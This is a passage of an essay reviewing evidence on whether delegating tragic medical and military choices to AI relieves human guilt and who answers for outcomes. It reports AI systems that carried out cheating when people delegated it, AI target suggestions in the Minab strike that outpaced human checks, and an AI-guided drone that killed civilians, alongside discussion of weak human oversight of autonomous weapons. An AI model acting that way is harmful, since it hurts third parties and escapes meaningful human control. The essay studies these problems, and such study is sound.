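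The psychologist Nils Köbis, the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan and their team ran 13 experiments on cheating with more than 8,000 people, according to Holistic News' *AI Teaches Us to Cheat. Scientists Discover a Disturbing Mechanism*. People cheated significantly more when they could delegate the task to AI, and did so most readily when they could give the machine a general goal without spelling out what it should do. The aim, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview about their work, is to design interfaces that make it harder to "hide behind the machine."

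This resembles a hospital board that tells a system to use its ventilators efficiently and never mentions age. But people who cheat know they could have been honest, and guilt might have stopped them, whereas a physician with one ventilator and two patients cannot save both. The relief from guilt that allows someone to cheat might do no harm in her case, or might even help her treat the next patient better. Evidence that AI weakens guilt therefore does not settle whether she should have that relief.

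Few experiments have measured guilt itself. Feier and colleagues describe one from 2017, by Christina Strobel and Oliver Kirchkamp, in which people divided money with either a human partner or a machine. Neither the guilt nor the responsibility that people reported differed significantly between the two. However, the experiment involved only a slightly unfair division of a small sum, so the result may not hold for decisions that lead to a death.

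### Why the findings diverge

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from what the researchers compared.

| Study | Comparison | Result | Was the choice tragic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faas and colleagues | One option or several | People felt less responsible with one | No |
| Salatino and colleagues | AI advice or none | People felt slightly less responsible with advice | Nearly, in some scenarios, but simulated |
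| Nyilasy and colleagues | AI or human teammate | The human got a larger share of responsibility beside an AI | No |
| Feier and colleagues | Delegating or not, to a machine or a person | Others were more lenient only when a machine had failed | No |
| Dobos and colleagues | Correct, incorrect or no AI labels | No detectable change in decisions | No |
| *Robots in the moral loop* | Robot or human adviser | About half of each group changed their answers | Yes, but imagined |

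Salatino's team compared AI advice with no advice, while Nyilasy's team compared an AI with another person, so both results could be true. Suppose a physician would feel 80 out of 100 responsible if she chose a patient alone, 70 if she chose with a machine, and 60 with a colleague. The machine would make her feel less responsible than choosing alone but more responsible than choosing with the colleague. A triage system might therefore relieve a physician who now decides alone, but make one who now shares the decision with a committee feel more responsible than before.

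The experiments also differed in how much people delegated. In most of them, people received advice or shared a task, and their feelings of responsibility changed modestly if at all. Faas and colleagues reduced the choice to a single option and found a much clearer effect. This roughly fits Danaher's argument, which implies that relief is complete only when the system decides alone. But participants with one option still had to press the button. None of the experiments on felt responsibility tested what people feel when a system makes a tragic choice without them.

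Imagining a choice is also different from making one. A participant who reads that she discriminated against loan applicants has done nothing wrong and will suffer no consequences, so she can easily accept 48 or 56 per cent of the responsibility. She may be describing what a decent employee *ought* to feel. People in the money and cheating experiments really acted, so they had a reason to want relief, and they behaved as if a machine provided some. This contrast has limits, because the cheating experiments measured dishonesty and not how anyone felt about it.

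Finally, the experiments that measured felt responsibility did so during the session or soon after it, but guilt and distress can take much longer to develop. A physician might feel little at first because a machine recommended the choice, then learn what happened to the patient and begin to wonder why she had not questioned the recommendation. Another might feel dreadful at first, then take comfort months later from the fact that the system had agreed with her. A questionnaire at the end of a one-hour session cannot show whether such changes occur.

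### A direct test of relief

Researchers cannot let someone die to study how a participant feels about it, but a smaller choice can be both real and tragic. Suppose a charity has two people on its waiting list who each need a hearing aid, and the researchers can pay for only one. Whoever misses out will have to wait at least a year. Both have agreed to let participants read about their lives. A participant who chooses one of them has good reason to think the other still had a claim to help.

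The researchers could assign participants at random to five groups:

1. The participant chooses alone.
2. She chooses together with another person.
3. She chooses after an AI system recommends one of the two.
4. The system shows her one name, and she confirms it.
5. She starts the system, which chooses alone.

To make the groups comparable, the system could copy choices that people in the first group made about similar pairs. Otherwise, participants might feel better just because they preferred the system's choice. Everyone should also learn the same amount about the person who missed out.

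Participants would rate their own responsibility separately from that of the machine or partner, which would avoid the problem with the slider. They should also be asked how guilty they feel about having made the choice and, separately, how bad they feel that the other person went without. If delegation removes only the duty to choose, the fifth group should feel less guilty about the choice but just as bad that the other person went without. The researchers could also let everyone give part of their fee to the person who missed out, since someone who says she feels no guilt but gives half her fee may still think she owes something.

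The researchers would repeat the questions after one month and six months. Danaher's argument implies that guilt about choosing will be lowest in the fifth group and stay low. Kirkpatrick's worry about responsibility without control suggests that guilt may be highest in the fourth group, where people formally approve a choice they did not really make. Separate observers, who knew how each choice came about, could decide how much to raise or lower each participant's fee. Their decisions would show whether the people who felt most relieved were also blamed least.

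The effect could be small. In their first experiment, Nyilasy and colleagues found a difference of 0.24 standard deviations. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the researchers would need this many people in each:

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.24^2} \approx 272$$

If a third of the participants dropped out within six months, the researchers would have to recruit about 408 per group, or 2,040 in all. They would also need to find out whether the participants who felt worst were the most likely to leave. Less is at stake in allocating a hearing aid than a ventilator, so if the machine brought no relief in the experiment, the burden might have been too light for anyone to need it. The researchers should therefore first check that people who choose alone still feel some guilt months later.

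## Evidence from hospitals and families

Medicine offers the closest thing to a field test of whether delegating tragic decisions relieves the people who would otherwise make them. Hospitals have long delegated some of these decisions to committees, written rules or, when a patient cannot speak, relatives. None of these is an AI system, but if delegation brings relief, physicians should feel better when a committee allocates ventilators, and so should parents when doctors decide for them.

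### Triage teams and scoring rules

Many American states have guidelines for hospitals that run out of ventilators. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* compared 26 of these guidelines during the Covid-19 pandemic. Fifteen recommended that each hospital form a triage committee of people who were not treating the patients, such as critical care physicians, senior nurses and medical ethicists. The other 11 did not discuss who should decide.

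The states thought a separate committee would be more objective than a physician committed to one of the patients. They also explicitly aimed to reduce moral distress among bedside clinicians. This relief may matter most when a hospital takes a ventilator from one patient to give it to another, which 22 of the guidelines discussed.

Most triage plans give priority to the patients who are most likely to survive. Planners have proposed ranking patients by algorithm or by organ failure score, which adds up points for how badly the lungs, kidneys and other organs are working. But *Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations* (Butler, Webster and colleagues, 2022) notes growing concern about whether these automatic methods are fair or effective. Many plans leave the final estimate of a patient's chance of survival to clinicians.

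Some people hope a procedure can also relieve guilt. In *Ethics Education in COVID-19*, preclinical medical students discussed how to allocate a ventilator. One group wanted a committee to take responsibility and a computer to calculate each patient's risk, so that the treating physician would not carry the "burden of guilt." This resembles Danaher's proposal, except that a committee would still be responsible for the result.

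Ontario and Alberta published triage frameworks but never used them. Even with these plans, many of the staff interviewed for *Experiences of Moral Distress in Canadian Intensive Care Unit Professionals* found the prospect of triage frightening, because they would have had to refuse care to people they could have helped.

### The Washington State simulations

Between December 2020 and February 2021, 41 clinicians and ethicists took part in 12 triage simulations in Washington State. Each team had at least two clinicians and one person with training or experience in ethics. After an hour of instruction, the team spent 90 minutes reading short, anonymous case summaries and sorting the patients into five categories by their chance of surviving to leave hospital. Butler and colleagues observed the sessions and interviewed 21 of the participants.

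The teams did not know how many ventilators were available, and someone else would have allocated them later. This division of labour comforted some of them. One critical care physician said that the task was only to estimate survival, "which is something we do all the time," and that taking part in real triage would now be easier. But if everyone in the process can describe their role this way, a patient may go without a ventilator without anyone feeling that they made the choice.

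Many participants could not keep that distance and found it hard not to feel personally responsible. Several physicians thought they had a professional duty to accept ultimate responsibility for their decisions. An ethicist compared the work to battlefield triage and said such choices carry "a very heavy, heavy moral price."

Participants also struggled with how little they knew. Physicians usually learn a lot by looking at a patient, but here they had only a page of data. One participant, an ethicist and nurse, felt that making decisions from information someone else had selected violated a clinician's basic obligations. Several said they chose the more hopeful category whenever they were unsure. This was kind to the patient they were assessing, but if every team did it, the top category would contain more patients than there were ventilators. The plan would then break the tie at random.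 One emergency physician objected that this felt like abandoning the plan's own principles, so lotteries may not relieve everyone as Danaher expects.

Over time, the teams became faster and discussed patients more abstractly. Another emergency physician recalled that people at first mentioned 80-year-olds they knew, but by the end were saying things like "65-year-old, diabetic. They're a yellow." The physician called this "clearer, but also colder," and other participants worried about becoming robotic. Even a panel of experienced people might therefore fail to give patients the recognition Susienka thinks they deserve.

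Participants felt better when the team reached agreement, and when they remembered that they were one part of a larger process supported by the hospital and the state. One emergency physician expected to sleep at night because of having "wrestled with it," and thought this honoured the patient in a way that following an algorithm could not. For this physician, the effort of choosing, which Danaher treats mainly as a burden, was a source of relief that a machine would take away.

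No patient's life depended on the teams' decisions, and the study had no comparison group. Hospitals had been encouraged to send senior staff who had already volunteered for triage, and such people may value human judgment more than most. Participants who compared their work with a computer's were comparing it with an imagined one. *Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice*, a Dutch simulation, also found that triage may distress the people who carry it out, and describes the decisions as potentially morally injurious.

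Both simulations support Danaher's claim that delegating to other people moves the burden onto them. They provide less evidence about how delegation affects the bedside physician. A committee and a machine would both spare her the choice, so their effects on her should be fairly similar. But the Washington participants only expected triage teams to protect bedside clinicians, and the study did not measure whether the teams do.

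### Physicians' first triage decisions

Chou, Abramson and colleagues (2021), in *Factors Related to Self-Reported Distress Experienced by Physicians*, surveyed doctors in New York State between 29 April and 1 May 2020, when hospitals were full. They analysed responses from 164 physicians who had treated Covid-19 patients. Each rated their distress during their first Covid-19 triage decision on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 6.1, and about a fifth gave a 9 or 10, which the researchers counted as severe distress.

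| Physicians | Number | Severe distress |
|---|---|---|
| Had received formal guidelines | 119 | 20.2% |
| Had not received guidelines | 45 | 22.2% |
| Said they had sufficient skills | 140 | 15.7% |
| Said they had insufficient skills | 24 | 50.0% |
| Decision matched their core values | 136 | 13.2% |
| Decision conflicted with their core values | 28 | 57.1% |

Neither guidelines nor a short training course had a measurable effect on distress. This doesn't show that guidelines have no effect, because the groups were small. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in severe distress, in percentage points, runs from a substantial benefit to a substantial harm:

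$$(20.2 - 22.2) \pm 1.96 \times 7.2 \approx -16 \text{ to } +12$$

Some physicians may also have received the guidelines only after their first decision, too late to help with it. The survey asked whether physicians had guidelines but didn't ask whether they followed them. A physician who has guidelines still has to choose, so her position is closer to getting advice from an AI system than to letting the system decide alone.

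The result for values is much stronger. After adjusting for age, experience and other differences, Chou and colleagues found that the odds of severe distress were about six times as high when the decision conflicted with the physician's values. Because only 28 physicians faced such a conflict, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20. Physicians who were already very distressed may have concluded afterwards that they had acted against their values. Only about 10 per cent of the health workers sent the wider survey answered it.

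If the link is causal, what a rule requires may matter more to the physician than whether she has one. The same would presumably apply to an AI system. A physician who thinks age should not count may get little relief from a system that counts it, at least if she has to disconnect the older patient's ventilator herself.

Rules can also cause distress by changing. One physician in *Moral Distress Trajectories of Physicians 1 Year after the COVID-19 Outbreak* felt like a judge playing God and "became like a robot to survive." Others felt a deep sense of injustice because the criteria for selecting patients kept changing or because colleagues interpreted them differently. A computer would apply one rule consistently, which should reduce the distress over differing interpretations. But if engineers updated the system every few weeks, two similar patients might get different answers in the same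 month, which could worsen the distress over changing criteria. *Experience of moral distress among doctors at emergency departments in Stockholm* also describes moral distress among doctors working with little flexibility and stricter triage criteria, though they were short of beds and staff too.

Taking a decision away from hospital staff won't necessarily make them feel better, because being left out can itself be distressing. Palmer and colleagues cite earlier research in which intensive care nurses reported more moral distress when they had no part in end-of-life decisions. In their own survey of veterans' hospitals, specialists in geriatrics and palliative care were less likely than other medical specialists to report intense or severe distress, although end-of-life decisions are a large part of their work. Practice may make such decisions easier to bear, or people who can bear them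 may choose those specialties.

### Parents who choose and parents who do not

The closest study of relief is *Tragic Choices* (2009), for which Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Sheena Iyengar interviewed French and American parents whose infants had died after doctors withdrew life support. The American parents had made the decision themselves, whereas in France the doctors had made it. The American parents expressed more guilt and doubt. The French parents grieved too, but were more inclined to see the death as unavoidable.

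French and American parents differ in many ways besides who made the decision, including what they expect of doctors. Botti, Orfali and Iyengar therefore also ran experiments in which people imagined being such a parent, and either made the choice or learned that a doctor had made it. The people who chose felt worse, largely because they saw themselves as the cause of the death. Yet they were reluctant to give the choice up. So a hospital that took such decisions away from parents might make them feel better but go against their wishes.

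This is good evidence for part of Danaher's argument, because the outcome was equally terrible whoever decided. But the parents handed the choice to a doctor, who can explain the decision, accept responsibility for it and sit with the family afterwards. If the French parents' relief depended on trusting somebody who did these things, a machine that decided alone would not reproduce it, though a machine might if they were relieved simply because they had not caused the death.

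*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that between a quarter and a third of hospitalised adults cannot make their own decisions when important ones are needed. A surrogate, usually a relative, then has to make the decision the patient would have made. Few patients leave written instructions, and these are often too vague to settle the question.

In a 2011 review that Funer and Hempeler quote, the bioethicists David Wendler and Annette Rid examined 40 studies and found that at least a third of surrogates carried an emotional burden, typically for months and sometimes for years. Surrogates reported stress, guilt and doubt about whether they had decided correctly. A few also described benefits, such as satisfaction at having supported the patient. Knowing what the patient wanted often made the burden lighter, which is the main reason to think that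 a machine could help.

### How a patient preference predictor would work

Suppose that a retired teacher is in a coma after a stroke, and her son must decide whether doctors should keep her on a ventilator. She left no instructions. In 2014 Rid and Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor* for such cases. It would work like this:

1. Researchers ask thousands of people which treatments they would want in various medical situations. They also record each person's age, religion, education, attitudes and so on.
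2. A statistical model learns which characteristics go with which preferences.
3. When the teacher loses the ability to decide, the hospital enters her characteristics into the model.
4. The model estimates how likely she is to want the treatment. If 70 per cent of similar people would refuse long-term ventilation, it might put her chance of refusing at 70 per cent.
5. Her son and the doctors take the estimate into account.

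Rid and Wendler described three ways to use the estimate, ranging from advice to something close to a system that decides alone. The estimate could inform the discussion, or the doctors could follow it unless the son objected. Under the strictest arrangement, they would follow it unless there was a compelling reason to think it contradicted her values. Other writers have suggested letting an "autonomy algorithm" decide for patients who have no legal surrogate.

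Under a newer proposal, the *personalised* patient preference predictor, engineers would further train a large language model on the teacher's own emails, social media posts or medical records, ideally with permission she had given in advance. The son could then ask this "digital psychological twin" what she would want. Brian Earp, Wendler, Rid and others defend the proposal in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026).

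### How accurate predictors are

The alternative to a predictor is to ask relatives, who are often wrong. Researchers can't ask a patient in a coma what she wants, so they ask healthy or at least competent people about imaginary situations and have their relatives guess the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes an analysis of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, in which the surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports median agreement of 71 per cent in research on dementia, with results ranging from 33 to 100 per cent. Surrogates may partly be reporting their own wishes. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients*, an October 2026 report in Psychiatric News, describes a study in which surrogates' values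 seemed to influence their recommendations for patients with dementia.

The first working predictor based on machine learning did slightly better. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The researchers trained one model on demographic data, another on information that hospitals are likely to have, and a third on richer data about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent.

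This is an achievement, since a partner has presumably had years to learn what the other person wants. But the result covers only one treatment, and the percentage is hard to judge without knowing how many people want that treatment. If 65 of every 100 people want resuscitation, someone who knows nothing about them can be right 65 per cent of the time by always guessing "yes".

Earp and colleagues hope that personal data will raise accuracy much further. They cite work by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, who interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a language-model copy of every one. The copies matched people's answers to a general social survey about 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This is not the same as being right 85 per cent of the time. If people repeat 80 per cent of their own answers, the copies would be right about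 68 per cent of the time:

$$0.85 \times 0.80 = 0.68$$

The questions also weren't about life support.

Other results vary widely. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), a study in Singapore, reports 86.7 per cent agreement with an AI agent designed to represent people in planning their future care. This is encouraging, but the participants could still speak for themselves, so the study did not test whether an agent can predict the wishes of someone who cannot. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) is more discouraging. Language models that were shown 20 of a person's decisions about allocating kidneys became little or no better at predicting that person's other decisions. A small conventional model trained on the same 20 examples was right about 82 per cent of the time when it had to choose a patient, so the examples contained enough information, but the language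 models did not use it. The personalised predictor may not have this problem, because it would retrain a language model instead of only showing it examples.

### Whether a predictor would bring relief

Supporters' claims about relief are still mostly hopes. Earp and colleagues write that a predictor might ease surrogates' stress by making them feel that the decision is not theirs alone. When they wrote this in April 2026, they had not finished a prototype of the personalised version, so they could not have tested this with one. The Swiss team measured accuracy and did not report how anyone felt. *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* (Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 44 papers for and against such tools, and only one was based on empirical research.

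The son's feelings would probably depend on whether the predictor agreed with him. Suppose he is one of 100 surrogates who each choose between continuing and stopping treatment. Surrogates are right 68 per cent of the time, the predictor is right 70.6 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated.

| Predictor and surrogate | Families out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Agree, and both are right | 48 |
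| Agree, and both are wrong | 9 |
| Disagree, and the predictor is right | 23 |
| Disagree, and the surrogate is right | 20 |

In 57 families, the predictor would confirm what the surrogate already thought. Those surrogates might well feel relieved, including the nine who were about to make the wrong choice. In the other 43, the surrogate would have to choose between trusting their own knowledge of the patient and trusting a predictor that was right only slightly more often when the two disagreed. In reality, surrogates and predictors would probably make some of the same mistakes and so disagree less often. But unless they nearly always agreed, the predictor would still comfort some families and trouble others.

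Benzinger and colleagues found critics who feared that a predictor would undermine surrogates' confidence when it disagreed with them. Others think surrogates would feel they had to prove the predictor wrong. Earp and colleagues accept that such conflict could be stressful and call for tests. They also suggest that disagreement could be useful, because it might make a son notice that he is following his own wishes rather than his mother's. Noticing this could improve his decision but also make him feel worse.

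They would let families decline to use the predictor, unless the patient was known to have wanted it used. This protects families from an unwelcome answer but does not fully protect them from guilt. A son who declines to use it and later doubts his decision may wonder what it would have predicted.

It is also unclear how far any relief would extend to other tragic choices. A predictor addresses doubt about what the patient wanted. If the teacher would clearly have refused the ventilator, her son knows that respecting her wishes means stopping it, though he may still hate doing so. But when two patients need the same ventilator, both may want it, and even an accurate prediction of their wishes would not settle which of them the physician should give it to.

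### Objections to predictors

Funer and Hempeler argue that even a perfect prediction of a patient's preferences would be a poor substitute for her decision. Writing instructions in advance is an exercise of her will, while a prediction is only evidence of what she would probably have preferred. They would rather use AI to help people discuss and record their wishes while they still can. This would also relieve families, and the surrogate would be following the patient's decision instead of a machine's estimate.

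Earp and colleagues agree that explicit instructions take priority, but note that hospitals have promoted them for decades with limited success. They cite a review that found no evidence that such planning influences decisions at the end of life or makes families happier with the care. They also suggest combining the two ideas. A predictor could draft instructions for the teacher, who could correct them before she became ill. This seems the most promising use of the technology, because she could catch its mistakes and her approval would make the document hers.

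*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* presents supporters of the personalised version with a dilemma. If the teacher's emails show what she wanted, her son can read them, and he will understand them in context better than a model would. If they do not, a language model has nothing relevant to learn from. The first objection is persuasive only if somebody can find the right email among tens of thousands. Earp and colleagues imagine a predictor citing an email from 1990 in which a man said he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate. But a search tool could find that email without predicting anything, and the family could judge it for themselves. Supporters can answer the second objection by saying that indirect evidence about someone's values may still improve a guess, though experiments would have to show whether it does.

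Predictors may also serve some patients worse than others. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust of medicine. A model could learn this pattern without distinguishing patients who want treatment from those who merely distrust the hospital. Benzinger and colleagues also report a worry that hospitals or insurers could tune a predictor to favour their budgets. A family who took comfort from a predictor tuned this way would be deceived, and the hospital would be hiding its own responsibility behind the patient's supposed wishes.

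*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in unexpected ways. Such changes limit the accuracy of relatives as much as that of any predictor. The same paper claims that surrogates are no more reliable than chance, which is hard to reconcile with their 68 per cent accuracy on questions that mostly have two answers.

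### Clinicians who work beside AI

Hospitals already use AI for less dramatic decisions. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (Clej, Fizedean and colleagues, 2026) looks for links between such systems and moral distress. In early 2025, the researchers surveyed 239 nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania. The hospital's software scored patients' risk of getting worse, reordered nurses' tasks by urgency and suggested text for their notes. The nurses read short scenarios and rated how likely they would be to dismiss or change the system's recommendation.

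Nurses who were tired of constant alerts were the most inclined to override them. Moral distress statistically explained part of this link, but less of it among nurses who felt safe speaking up in their teams. Perhaps frequent alerts pressure nurses to act against their judgment, and the resulting distress makes them resist the system. If so, being able to question alerts openly with their team would relieve some of the strain. But Clej and colleagues measured everything at the same time, so nurses who already disliked the system may have found its alerts more tiresome and distressing.

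The measures of moral distress and of the intention to override alerts overlap. The researchers scored moral distress partly by asking nurses whether they felt pressured to follow a system's recommendation that conflicted with their clinical judgment. A nurse who often disagrees with the system will probably say yes and also intend to override its alerts. The study reports that 27 per cent of nurses tended to trust AI too much, 41 per cent had balanced trust and 32 per cent resisted it. The researchers formed these groups from scores for things such as fatigue, sleep and resilience, not from the nurses' trust in AI, so the labels should be treated with some caution.

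This is the only one of these hospital studies in which the participants worked with AI, but it concerns neither delegation nor tragic choices, because the nurses could reject any alert and most alerts presumably had a right answer. The researchers could not check what the nurses did because the hospital's software logs were unavailable. Only about a fifth of the nurses had formal training in any of the tools.

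The pressure to follow a system against one's judgment is close to Jameton's original idea of moral distress, with software in place of the institution. A nurse who defies the system may suffer differently if she dismisses a warning and the patient dies, because she may feel a kind of guilt she would not have felt without the warning. The survey cannot separate these experiences, because it combined several kinds of constraint into one score and measured intentions rather than past decisions. To separate them, researchers would have to ask nurses about particular cases in which they disagreed with the system, and compare those who followed it with those who did not, both when the system was right and when it was wrong.

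Earp and colleagues describe a study of German anaesthetists and internists who were generally hesitant about preference predictors. The physicians feared that nobody could explain the predictions and that patients would lose their individuality, but they also thought AI might reduce bias and save time in ethical decisions. None of these expectations directly concerns guilt, and a physician who considers a predictor fair and efficient could still feel guilty after following it.

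## Who answers for the outcome, and what oversight requires

How guilty a physician feels has little effect on whether she has to answer for a death. Hospitals, armies and courts usually decide that by role, so whoever signs the order, commands the unit or holds the licence has to explain what happened. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* calls such arrangements accountability frameworks and distinguishes them from everyday praise and blame. An organisation's rules can require things that ordinary blame does not, such as a meeting with every bereaved family.

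Assigning responsibility by role works best when the person in the role also controls the outcome, and AI can separate the two. Suppose a hospital's rules say the physician on duty makes every ventilator decision. Her name goes on the chart even if an AI system showed her only one patient, while the people who chose the system's threshold appear nowhere in the record. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn of a similar gap in war, where the person who is legally responsible may not be the one who is morally responsible.

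### Command responsibility and Directive 3000.09

In everyday military usage, a commander answers for whatever her unit does, and her superiors can dismiss her for it. Criminal law is narrower. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a military commander is guilty of her subordinates' crimes if, roughly:

1. she had effective control over them;
2. she knew or should have known that they were committing crimes or about to;
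3. she failed to take reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or have them punished.

This doctrine, called command responsibility, fits autonomous weapons badly. A machine cannot commit a crime, so unless a person committed one, the commander had no subordinate's crime to prevent. Prosecutors could charge her for deciding to use the weapon, but they would usually have to prove intent or knowledge. A commander who carelessly trusted a bad system might escape both charges, though her superiors could still discipline her.

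The Pentagon tries to assign duties earlier, through Directive 3000.09, whose first version Scharre's team wrote. The 2023 version, quoted in Simpson's *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." It requires that such weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but a person does not have to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them.

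The definition leaves out software that only recommends targets to an officer. A system that shows her a single target can therefore be deployed without the special review, even if it determines the outcome as much as an autonomous weapon would.

Simpson thinks advisory systems deserve more scrutiny. He starts with the 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game shocked expert commentators, and the program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. The move proved decisive. Simpson expects military systems to make similar recommendations, which look wasteful or dangerous to experts but turn out to be right. A commander who receives such advice is accountable whether or not she follows it. If she rejects it, she can defend herself by accepted military standards, but if she follows it and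 people die, she may be unable to explain why it seemed a good idea. Accountability therefore gives her a reason to ignore the advice that would have helped her most. Simpson also argues that there can be harms for which nobody is to blame, even when a person approves every action.

### The Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. More than 150 people died, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, while UN investigators counted 157, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*.

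American forces were relying heavily on AI at the time. Palantir's Maven Smart System combined radar, satellite and drone data into one picture of the battlefield, matched targets to units and generated plans of attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. It has not been publicly established whether either system proposed the Minab site. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), when reporters asked in March whether AI had played a role, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office referred them to US Central Command, which declined to comment.

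The best-supported explanation for the strike is old data. According to Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, the school building had once belonged to a neighbouring military compound, and the targeting data still showed it as part of the compound years after the two were separated. Accounts differ on why the error was not caught. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, says that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the analyst's note because the military's systems were not connected. A CNN report carried by KEYT says that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, for "expediency." Both accounts may be true, but the first implicates whoever maintained the databases, and the second implicates commanders who could have waited.

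Sources told the news site Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame for the deadly school strike in Iran (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Lawfare similarly argues that the fault lay in how the Pentagon selects targets, whether or not AI was involved. They are probably right about where the error came from. But when a system proposes 1,000 targets in a day, someone has to check each one. If each check took half an hour, the checks would take 500 hours, or about 42 officers on 12-hour shifts. An army without those officers has to check less carefully or strike more slowly. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

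Whether the strike was a crime is also disputed. According to an Associated Press report in Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The United States could still have been mistaken about what the building was. Moffett explains that the finding rests on the US failure to do everything feasible to verify the target. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report.

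Few people have publicly answered for the deaths. American investigators set out to interview everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike, according to Michigan Public (2026). Their findings reached Central Command in April. A US official told CNN that the delay since then was due to failures going back years, with several layers of possible mistakes (Egypt Independent, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, 2026). In May, Shalev writes, the head of Central Command acknowledged that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). As of mid-September, the administration had neither published the findings nor directly accepted responsibility. In October, *Hegseth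 Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that publication would wait until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

If Kiener is right that one person's duty to answer does not shrink because others share it, the official's explanation is a reason for more people to answer. Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. These changes may prevent another such strike, but the families cannot learn from them who decided to attack the school, or why.

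Whoever approved the Minab target believing it was a naval base saw no conflict between moral claims, so for that person it was not a tragic choice. The moral burden may still be heavy. A sailor who launched a missile at coordinates supplied by someone else is in much the same position as Williams's lorry driver, and while officials stay silent she has no way to find out whether anyone thinks she was at fault.

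### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. The New York Times reported in August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) calls these the first documented civilian deaths from such a drone.

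There is good physical evidence that the drone used AI. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found a small Nvidia computer and readable, unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreckage. But the account comes from Ukrainian officials and from specialists who examined the wreckage, and it leaves some doubt about what the AI did. Operators had set the drone's direction. Moffett says that its software was trained to attack fuel canisters and that it miscalculated its flight path. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) adds that the drone hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target.

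If so, the drone did not choose these three people, though it may have chosen a target. They died because it flew into something, which a remotely controlled drone can also do. We can assign blame without explaining the drone's last seconds, because somebody decided to send it towards a petrol station in a city, and somebody decided that it should attack fuel canisters. Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime. Both decisions are fairly easy to trace in principle, and we can trace them without deciding whether a machine can be responsible.

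Nobody in Russia is publicly known to have explained the attack or accepted responsibility for it. Nvidia, which made the computer, has a much weaker connection to the deaths. It does not sell the device in Russia, but resellers make it available (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). Nvidia might owe an explanation of how it controls resale, but hardly of why the drone flew where it did.

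### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but no treaty specifically regulates them. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so a single state can block them. The draft under negotiation, known as the rolling text, would prohibit weapons that armies cannot use lawfully and require human judgement and control over others. According to Moffett, more than 70 states said in early September 2026 that they wanted to move forward with treaty negotiations, ahead of the convention's review conference in Geneva that November. El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons that operate without human involvement, while some experts argue that they are safer.

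A treaty of this kind would apply to the Zaporizhzhia drone, but it would probably do little about a strike like the one on Minab, where people approved the target.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

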